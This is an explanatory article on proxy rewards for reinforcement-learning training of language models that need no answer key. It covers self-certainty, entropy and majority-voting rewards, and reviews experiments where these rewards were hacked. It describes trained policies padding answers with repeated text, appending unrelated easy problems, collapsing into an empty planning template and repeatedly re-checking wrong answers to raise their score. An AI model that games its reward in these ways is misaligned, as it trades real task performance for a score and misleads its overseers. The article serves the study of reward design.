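# Proxy rewards built from model confidence and input-perturbation search, and how they lead to reward hacking

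## Proxy rewards and reward hacking: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the simplest case, the reward comes from an answer key, with 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. But answer keys cost money to write, and many tasks don't have one, so researchers have tried rewards that don't need a key. Some are higher when the model is more confident. Others are based on how the answer responds to changes in the question or picture. These rewards are proxies for what the designer wants, and a model can learn to increase them without getting better at the task.

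### The training loop

Training starts from a model that can already write. Given a prompt, the model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. A *rollout* is one complete sampled output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this setup with classical reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, the world changes and the agent acts again. A language model usually gets one prompt, writes one completion and receives a single reward for the whole completion, which doesn't show how much each token contributed.

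A reward is hard to use on its own because a score of 0.6 may be good for a hard question but poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, addresses this by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and comparing their rewards. Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

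$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four rollouts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by four; dividing by three gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollout and lowers it for those in the other three. A clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from changing any probability. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

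If the rewards are instead 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This is harmless when the rewards come from an answer key, but when they measure something like confidence, a tiny difference between two rollouts can move the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

The method works well when the reward is good. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every update and rewarded correct final answers and use of a required format. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

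### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Many training runs limit how far the model's output distribution moves during training, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if the two are identical. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer Sydney with probability 0.4 and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth with probability 0.2 each. After some training, it answers Sydney with probability 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is the sum, over the four answers, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.18 nats, where the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

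The KL penalty subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from what training maximises. A larger β holds the policy closer to a reference model, usually the one that training began with. In practice the penalty is often small or absent. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the shift in the example would incur a penalty of 0.00018, while advantages are typically around 1. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty stopped tying the policy to the original model. *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too. Omitting it is defensible when the reward comes from an answer key, but becomes riskier the less one trusts the reward.

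### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is the score that measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training uses instead. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, rightly calls the true reward an idealisation. In practice, researchers use an independent test, such as held-out questions with known answers or an expert's review. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises under optimisation while the true reward stalls or falls. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course.

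Rewards based on answer keys are also proxies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that maths rewards usually leave out the intermediate steps and are sometimes based on a misreading of the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. The difference between these "verified" rewards and rewards built from model confidence or from changes to the input is therefore partly one of degree.

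*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a pair of reward functions, one proxy and one true, is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 versus 0) but less true reward (1 versus 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no such reversal exists.

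That second result depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A language model is a randomised policy, so practically every imperfect reward for one is hackable by this definition. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't help distinguish a decent proxy from a terrible one. The definition also considers what could go wrong under any possible policy, so it does not predict what a given training run will do.

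*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, relative to a base policy such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that base policy. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition is closer to an engineer's worry that training made the model worse.

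### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage develops when a policy is trained against a proxy reward. Their proxy was a *reward model*, a separate network that learns from pairwise comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy and checked its gold score during training.

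The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). A little calculus gives the shape. The peak lies at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the whole gain is gone at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is about 2.7 times as far out, if the formula holds that far. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

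In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings. Still, it is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the penalty depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of whether its answers get better or worse.

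These results come from GPT-3-era models, with a machine standing in for the humans, but later work has found a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons to find out how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Optimising beyond $K \approx \log M$ brings no further gain and risks harm. Because this limit is logarithmic, doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number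 of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

A reward without human labels uses no comparisons, so $M = 0$. Aouad and colleagues assume that the starting policy picks answers with no information about their quality, so their bound on the gain is zero in this case. A label-free reward can improve a model only if the model already contains information about which answers are good.

### Why confidence might serve as a reward

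In the simplest reading, a model's *confidence* in an answer is the probability it gives to that answer. *Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign flipped. In the Australian capitals example, training changes the probabilities from 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy falls from 1.33 to 0.94 nats. Four equal probabilities would give 1.39, the maximum for four answers, and complete certainty would give 0.

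These numbers don't depend on which answer is correct. If the model's probabilities for Sydney and Canberra were swapped, the entropy would be the same, even though the model would now give most of its probability to the right answer instead of a wrong one. The link between confidence and correctness is called *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. If only 40% of them are correct, it is overconfident.

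On many tasks, a model is more often right when it is confident. When Guo and colleagues took their trained model's most common answer to each AIME problem, rather than a single sampled answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The most common answer is the one the model favours, so its preferences on that exam carried information about which answers were right. However, the model already solved most of the problems and had been trained against an answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) survey this kind of reward in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and list the link between confidence and correctness as the assumption the methods depend on.

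Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt, so the useful measure is the proxy's *selection error*, or how often it prefers the worse of two outputs. A model can look well calibrated across a thousand questions because its confidence is high on the easy ones and low on the hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't indicate which of its sixteen attempts at a hard question is correct.

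### Two families of reward, and what does the scoring

A *confidence reward* is computed either from the policy's token probabilities or from agreement among its rollouts, as in majority voting. Self-certainty, for example, measures how peaked the token probabilities are. A second family of proxy rewards uses *input perturbation*, a controlled change to the input. A designer can reword a question and reward an unchanged answer, or mask the relevant part of an image and reward a changed answer.

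Unlike an answer key, confidence scores and perturbation scores both measure a model's behaviour. The key for the Australian question is "Canberra" throughout training. But if the model being measured is the policy, every update changes both the policy and how its answers are scored.

The capitals show how much this matters. Start again with Sydney at 0.4 and the other three at 0.2, and let the reward for an answer be the probability that a scoring model gives it. Three kinds of scorer are possible:

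- **The current policy.** The average reward begins at 0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28. Sydney earns the most, so training makes Sydney more likely, which raises the reward for Sydney, and so on until the policy always answers Sydney and the average reward is 1. Accuracy has gone from 20% to zero.
- **A frozen copy of the starting model.** Sydney still earns the most, and the policy still ends up always answering Sydney. But the copy goes on giving Sydney 0.4, so the average reward stops at 0.4.
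- **A separately trained reward model.** Its scores reflect comparisons that came from outside the policy. If those comparisons favoured Canberra, training can move the policy to Canberra, against its initial preference.

If the model had started with 0.4 on Canberra, the first two scorers would have produced exactly the same rewards, and accuracy would have risen from 40% to 100%. Someone looking only at the reward curve could not tell the two runs apart.

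Freezing the scorer keeps scores comparable over time but doesn't make them accurate. A score of 0.4 from the frozen copy means the same at the end of the run as at the start, whereas if the current policy does the scoring, a rise in score mixes a change in the answers with a change in the scale. But the frozen copy's mistakes are also fixed, and a policy under training can drift towards outputs that the copy overrates.

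A separately trained reward model has the same weakness, as the gold-model experiments show. Guo and colleagues did not use such models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They did use one for general helpfulness, where they had no rule to check answers against, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage, because longer use risked hacking.

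Wahi separates adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which people repair the evaluator after the policy has exploited it and the policy then adapts to the repair. A policy that scores itself fits neither description well, because its evaluator changes at every step without anyone repairing it. Self-scoring is the usual arrangement for confidence rewards, since the formulas that He and colleagues collect from the literature use the probabilities of the policy being trained.

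## Rewards computed from token probabilities

The training software already has the policy's token probabilities at every step, so the confidence reward that takes the least compute is a summary of them. It needs no answer key or second model and, unlike majority voting, no final answer that software can extract and compare. He et al. list five such summaries from the literature. All of them tend to rise as the model grows more confident, but they treat length and unlikely tokens differently, which affects how training goes wrong.

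### Five formulas

For a rollout of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the policy's probability distribution over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens at step $t$, and let $y_t$ be the token sampled at that step.

*Self-certainty* is the reward in Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It compares each distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, $1/V$:

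$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

The score is zero if the model has no preference between tokens, and it has no upper limit.

Two other methods, EM-RL and RENT, use *negative token entropy*, which can't rise above zero:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

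A second version of EM-RL uses the *average log-probability* of the tokens that the policy actually drew:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(y_t)$$

He and colleagues call the average log-probability reward trajectory-level entropy. The name fits because the policy samples each token from $p_t$, so the expected value of $\ln p_t(y_t)$ at each step is $-H(p_t)$. The average log-probability is therefore a noisier version of the entropy reward.

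RLSC uses the *product* of the same token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole text:

$$r = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

Finally, RLSF uses the *gap* between the most likely and second most likely token, summed over the positions $A$ of the final answer and divided by a constant $M$:

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t\in A}\left[p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right]$$

This formula scores only the answer tokens, so the reasoning before them affects the reward only by changing their probabilities. This is a weak check on the reasoning, because a chain that ends by stating a wrong number makes that number almost certain to appear in the final answer too.

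A vocabulary of four tokens shows how the scores differ at a single step.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy (nats) | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.002 |

The self-certainty in the first row is calculated by first multiplying each probability by four, which gives 3.88, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.36, −3.22, −3.22 and −3.22. Their average is −2.08, and flipping the sign gives 2.08.

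In the first two rows, the more peaked distribution scores better on every measure, as expected. In the third row, the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, yet it gets the highest self-certainty in the table. This happens because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises mostly when unlikely tokens become even less likely. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the two or three serious candidates hardly affect the average. The name is therefore slightly misleading, since the score can be very high while the probability is split between different next tokens. This may also make self-certainty a gentler training signal, because a policy can raise it without settling every choice between plausible continuations. He and colleagues describe it as less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

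### What the formulas do to length

Multiplying token probabilities penalizes long texts. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens scores 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and a text of 100 tokens scores 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. Even if each token in the longer text has a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.37, about the same as for the 10-token text. Step-by-step solutions often run to hundreds of tokens, so the easiest way for a model to raise this reward is to write shorter solutions.

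Dividing by the length removes that incentive but rewards the model for adding predictable text. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token. If the model appends 300 tokens of repeated text with 0.02 nats each, the average falls to (50 + 6)/400 = 0.14 nats, which improves the reward without changing the solution. Repeated text works as filler because a language model usually gives high probability to a phrase that has just appeared several times.

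The policy can also improve an average by dropping the uncertain parts. If half of the 100 tokens have 0.9 nats each and the other half 0.1, deleting the uncertain half lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.1. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two is better than one* that words such as "however", "because" and "suppose" tend to come at high-entropy positions and often connect the steps of a chain of reasoning. A reward for low average entropy discourages such words. An averaged score therefore favours text with the highest share of predictable tokens, whatever its length, and the policy can raise that share by padding or by cutting.

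Experiments mostly bear this out. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. They compared majority voting with four of the token-level rewards, leaving out the top-two gap, and tuned the settings separately for each. With the product, the responses became shorter and more confident, and they were too brief to be useful. With negative entropy and with average log-probability, the model padded its responses with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority voting got worse most slowly, and neither *collapsed* within one pass through the problems. (Collapse is the stage of training at which accuracy falls steeply while the proxy reward stays high or rises.)

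He and colleagues suggest that normalising for length, for example by averaging the log-probabilities, would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. That seems right, but average log-probability is one of the two rewards that produced repetition in the same experiment, so this change would replace overly short text with repetitive text.

Zhao and colleagues ran into both problems on an older generation of models. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of the product, its accuracy and response length dropped sharply. With the length-normalised version, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote ever longer responses until training became unstable. Negative entropy did even worse on the 1.5B model, which after a few updates produced the same character for every prompt. This model already wrote a fair amount of repetitive text before training, which the reward could amplify. On the 3B model,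 negative entropy reached about the same peak accuracy as self-certainty, but accuracy then declined steadily and responses again grew longer.

### Intuitor

Intuitor differs from GRPO only in scoring each rollout by its self-certainty instead of checking it against an answer key. In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 128 problems per update, seven rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005. One pass through the data takes about 59 updates.

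The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B as percentages. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 is a 500-problem test set from MATH. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a program's output.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
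| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor's reward contains no information about the right answers, yet training with it came close to training with the answer key in maths and beat it in code, although the training problems contained no code. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave each response a random reward of 0 or 1, performance got much worse, so the gain isn't just a side effect of running reinforcement learning on this model.

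The 1.5B model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it surely didn't learn arithmetic in 59 updates. Before training it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and much of the improvement must come from no longer doing that. The advantage in code is sensitive to the KL coefficient. The 3B model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with a coefficient of 0.005, 13.0% with 0.01, and 8.1% with no KL penalty, which is below the untrained model's score. The maths scores barely changed between these settings.

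The results also contain an early hint of trouble. After 10 updates, Intuitor's 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, well ahead of the run with the answer key at the same point. By the end, its scores were 79.2% and 61.2%, and the answer-key run had overtaken it on both. The declines are small enough to be noise, but the remaining 49 updates added no measurable gain in maths.

Zhao and colleagues also tested for reward hacking by comparing training on scores from the current policy with training on scores from a frozen copy of the base model. Around the hundredth update, the policy trained with the frozen scorer learned to append a second, easy problem and its solution to each answer, which is the padding trick from the arithmetic above. Its responses suddenly got longer and its accuracy collapsed. The policy that scored itself kept training steadily, and Zhao and colleagues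 conclude that scoring with the current policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with larger models make that conclusion look too strong. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and increasingly as training went on, although the current policy was doing the scoring. They got stable runs by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling 16 responses per problem. With those changes, the 7B and 14B models matched or slightly exceeded the answer-key runs on MATH500. The scorer was the same before and after the changes, so the new settings, rather than the scorer, seem to have kept the models from adding unrelated problems here.

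After training with Intuitor, correct answers on MATH500 still had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and the separation was clearer than in the model trained with the answer key. This also counts in Intuitor's favour, as evidence against hacking at that point in the run. However, the test pools answers to all 500 problems, so the separation may partly reflect which problems are easy, and GRPO can't learn from differences between problems.

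### Direct maximisation and policy-gradient weighting

Self-certainty is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so one can increase it without reinforcement learning by using it as the training objective and following its gradient. Each update then makes the next-token distributions more peaked along every sampled text, regardless of the text's quality.

GRPO uses the score less directly. It computes the self-certainty of each rollout, then treats it as a fixed number that only determines which rollouts become more likely. Suppose four rollouts score 15.2, 15.0, 15.0 and 15.0. Direct maximisation adjusts the model to raise all four scores, whereas GRPO makes the first rollout more likely and the other three less likely. If all four scores were equal, GRPO would do nothing, but direct maximisation would still adjust the model to raise them.

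Zhao and colleagues compared maximising self-certainty directly with using it only as a relative weight in GRPO. With direct maximisation, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The GRPO version trained stably and reached a higher accuracy. They argue that the relative weighting mitigates reward hacking.

Relative weighting plausibly helps, since it removes the most direct way to inflate the score. But the score can still rise indirectly, because making the tokens of the highest-scoring rollout more likely also tends to make the distributions they are sampled from more peaked. The next batch then contains more text of that kind, and the most predictable rollout again scores highest. Whether this matters in practice depends on how long training continues. The stable run that Zhao and colleagues show next to the entropy reward lasted two passes through MATH, or roughly 117 updates.

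### What happened in longer runs

Joarder and colleagues trained with Intuitor's reward for up to 340 updates. They kept the GRPO update, the seven rollouts per problem and the KL coefficient of 0.005, and used 126 problems per update. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, alongside that of a run with the same settings that was rewarded using an answer key.

| Model | Intuitor, peak | Intuitor, end | Answer key, end |
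|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.9% (update 40) | 0.0% (update 340) | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.5% (update 40) | 0.0% (update 340) | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% (update 20) | 0.0% (update 240) | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 76.0% (update 40) | 61.5% (update 200) | 83.4% |

The peaks all come before the point where Intuitor's original one-pass runs ended. The 3B model was still at 73.3% after 160 updates, so its slow decline is compatible with the stability that Zhao and colleagues saw over two passes. For that model at least, the two papers may cover different stretches of the same curve. The answer-key runs held up under identical settings, so GRPO or the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the declines.

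I would give the 7B run less weight because Joarder and colleagues reused their settings for the smaller models instead of the adjusted ones that Zhao and colleagues had needed at this size.

Each result also comes from a single run. From update 120 onwards, however, the 7B model answered no GSM8K problem correctly in eight attempts at each, and no MATH500 problem in sixteen.

On the 1.5B model, average entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats within 60 updates, while accuracy was still close to its peak. The responses eventually shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. Joarder and colleagues print five responses from update 240, all of which follow one template. The model writes that it will take a systematic approach, names a first step such as finding Carl's weight, writes that it will proceed step by step, names the first step again and stops. It never calculates anything or gives an answer.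 These five are the shortest failures, but the same template recurs across most of the test set. The entropy of such text is between 0.03 and 0.17 nats, where 0.17 is the value for the four-token distribution with 0.97 on one token, so the template earns a high self-certainty reward.

The 3B model's collapse may be narrower than its final score of 0.0% on GSM8K suggests. It still scored 28.0% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options per question, down from a peak of 39.3%. Joarder and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of answers. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to produce the template mainly in response to the training prompt. The maths tests used the same style of prompt as training, while MMLU-Pro used a different style with five worked examples.

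A second group found the same divergence in shorter runs. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor for one pass through MATH, which took 115 updates of 64 problems each. Between updates 30 and 80, mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero accuracy as its self-certainty rose. Accuracy did not always fall to zero, though, and in another comparison in the paper, Intuitor ended with 24.6% accuracy on its training batches.

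Some failures contained actual working instead of an empty template. Lu and colleagues show two answers to a problem about the divisors of 284, one from Intuitor's best checkpoint and one from its last. The earlier answer is correct, with 2,691 tokens and a self-certainty of 93.74. The later answer is wrong, with 3,641 tokens and a self-certainty of 101.60. It calculates that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but omits 142 from the list of divisors, then "checks" the incomplete list several times. The repeated checking is predictable text, so it can raise the average self-certainty without correcting the mistake.

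So the claim that policy-gradient weighting mitigates hacking holds in comparison with direct maximisation and for fairly short runs, but not in general. In most of these longer runs, Intuitor reached much the same outcome as direct maximisation, only later.

### Why normalising certainty doesn't prevent this

Normalising the scores within each group stops answers to easy questions from getting high rewards just because models are usually more certain about them. It also removes the scale of self-certainty, which depends on vocabulary size.

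But normalisation can't remove a bias that differs between answers to the same question. For example, four answers might each have a probability of 0.9 per token, with one 100 tokens long and three 120 tokens long. The logarithm of the product of the token probabilities is −10.5 for the shorter answer and −12.6 for each of the others. After normalisation, the shorter answer gets the same advantage as if it were the only correct one.

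Normalisation also limits the size of an advantage. Lu and colleagues prove that, with $G$ rollouts per question and the sample standard deviation, no advantage can exceed $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, which is about 2.5 for eight rollouts. They construct a small example to show that training can still go wrong when updates are bounded.

In the example, a model writes two tokens, and only the first determines whether the answer is correct. The first token can be B, C or W, with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and only C is correct. The second token is completely unpredictable after B, fairly predictable after C and very predictable after W, so self-certainty is highest for W and lowest for B. At first, training mostly moves probability from B to C, because W is so rare, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 19% to about 52%. As W becomes more common, it begins to displace C, and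 the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero while the expected self-certainty grows without limit.

In this example, the reward ranks C and W wrongly from the start and its ranking never changes, but the error does no visible harm while W is rare. The early rise in accuracy is real and gives no sign of what follows. The proof assumes no KL penalty and a far simpler model than any language model, so it establishes only that normalised updates can produce such a curve. Still, the curve clearly resembles those from the training runs.

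Lu and colleagues also tested whether the exact size of the scores matters. They gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain answers out of eight and 0 to the rest, which keeps the ranking but discards the differences between scores. Accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 75.9% after 20 updates and ended at 6.1%. Rescaling the scores won't help much if the ranking itself is the problem.

Scale matters when self-certainty is added to another reward. Joarder and colleagues combined it with a reward for agreement among answers. When they added the raw scores and then normalised the sum, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence on the gradient as agreement. Normalising each reward separately before adding them brought the two to a similar size. This makes the intended weights meaningful, but self-certainty still ranks the answers in the same way.

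### Creative writing

Token probability is most weakly linked to quality in creative writing. A model that is confident in its answer to a maths problem is often right, but the most probable next sentence in a story is often one that readers have seen many times before. Rewards computed from token probabilities are still tempting for stories and poems because they work on any text, whereas majority voting needs answers that software can compare.

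A reward equal to the average log-probability of a story's tokens favours stock phrases over unexpected wording. If every token in a ten-token opening has a probability of 0.9, the average is −0.11. If three of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the average falls to −1.46, whether they form a striking image or a mistake. Using the product of the probabilities also favours very short stories, while averaging lets a model score well by repeating a refrain indefinitely. Rewarding improbable text would be no better, because random words are improbable too.

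Some evidence suggests that brief training on self-certainty doesn't make a model's general writing trivial. On AlpacaEval, where a stronger model judges responses to everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate rose from 3.7% to 7.1% after Intuitor training on MATH. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the test that corrects for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain. But they trained on maths, and following instructions better is different from writing a good story. Training on stories would push the stories themselves towards predictable text, and there would be no test set with an answer key to show when quality started to fall.

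## Rewards computed from agreement among sampled answers

Token probabilities measure a model's confidence within a single rollout. Another way to measure confidence is to give the model the same question many times and count how often it reaches the same answer. This takes more computation, but padding and repetition don't increase the reward by themselves, because only the final answers are compared.

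### Majority voting

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this count into a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each question goes through five steps:

1. Sample 64 rollouts from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each one.
3. Take the most common answer as the *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the correct answer.
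4. Keep 32 of the rollouts, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Update the policy with GRPO, and hold a new vote the next time the question comes up.

For example, if eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7, the pseudo-label is 12. The first four rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The "majority" answer is the most common one, and it may have far less than half of the votes.

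After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. However, the Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of rewarding Qwen3-8B-Base. The model reached 89.8% on GSM8K with majority voting, 80.7% with self-certainty and 87.3% with an answer key. On MATH-500, the three scores were within three points of each other.

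Part of the gain in TTRL probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% on the hardest. If its errors came mainly from weakness at maths, the gap should be much larger. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. The untrained model probably often wrote at length without giving a usable answer.

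The pseudo-labels were often wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% were correct at the start, yet *reward accuracy* (the share of rollouts given the same reward the answer key would give) was 92%. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If the wrong answers are scattered, most differ from the pseudo-label and rightly earn 0, even when the pseudo-label is wrong.

That 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because most rewards can be right even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose 5 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 25 are all different and wrong. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, yet 25 of the 32 rewards (78%) are right. Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be right 94% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from it. GRPO gives the five rollouts with the shared wrong answer an advantage of +2.32 and all the others −0.43.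 The two correct rollouts therefore get the same advantage as the 25 scattered wrong ones, so lucky hits can't explain how a policy learns from a question like this.

### Counting answers by meaning

Majority voting treats two answers as different if the software can't match them, which rules out most questions with answers in ordinary sentences. EMPO, another label-free method, first groups the answers into clusters with the same meaning. As He and colleagues write its reward, a rollout earns the share of the $G$ rollouts that fall in its cluster $C(y)$:

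$$r(y) = \frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

In the example with eight rollouts, EMPO gives a reward of 0.5 to the answer 12, 0.25 to 15, and 0.125 each to 9 and 7. The resulting advantages are 0.96 for 12, −0.58 for 15, and −1.35 for both 9 and 7. EMPO therefore penalises the second most common answer less than the answers that occur only once, whereas majority voting gives every answer except 12 an advantage of −1.

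The softer reward still favours the largest cluster. Its average is the sum of the squared cluster shares, the same quantity as in the Australian capitals example, where the current policy scored its own answers. That average is highest when one cluster contains every answer. EMPO also adds a source of error, because it has to group answers by meaning. If a vague answer is put in the same cluster as several specific ones, the policy could get a higher reward by being vague.

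### How voting sharpens the distribution

*Sharpening* means moving a model's probability towards outputs that were already more likely. He et al. derive how fast majority voting does this for a single question, under an idealised update that finds the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

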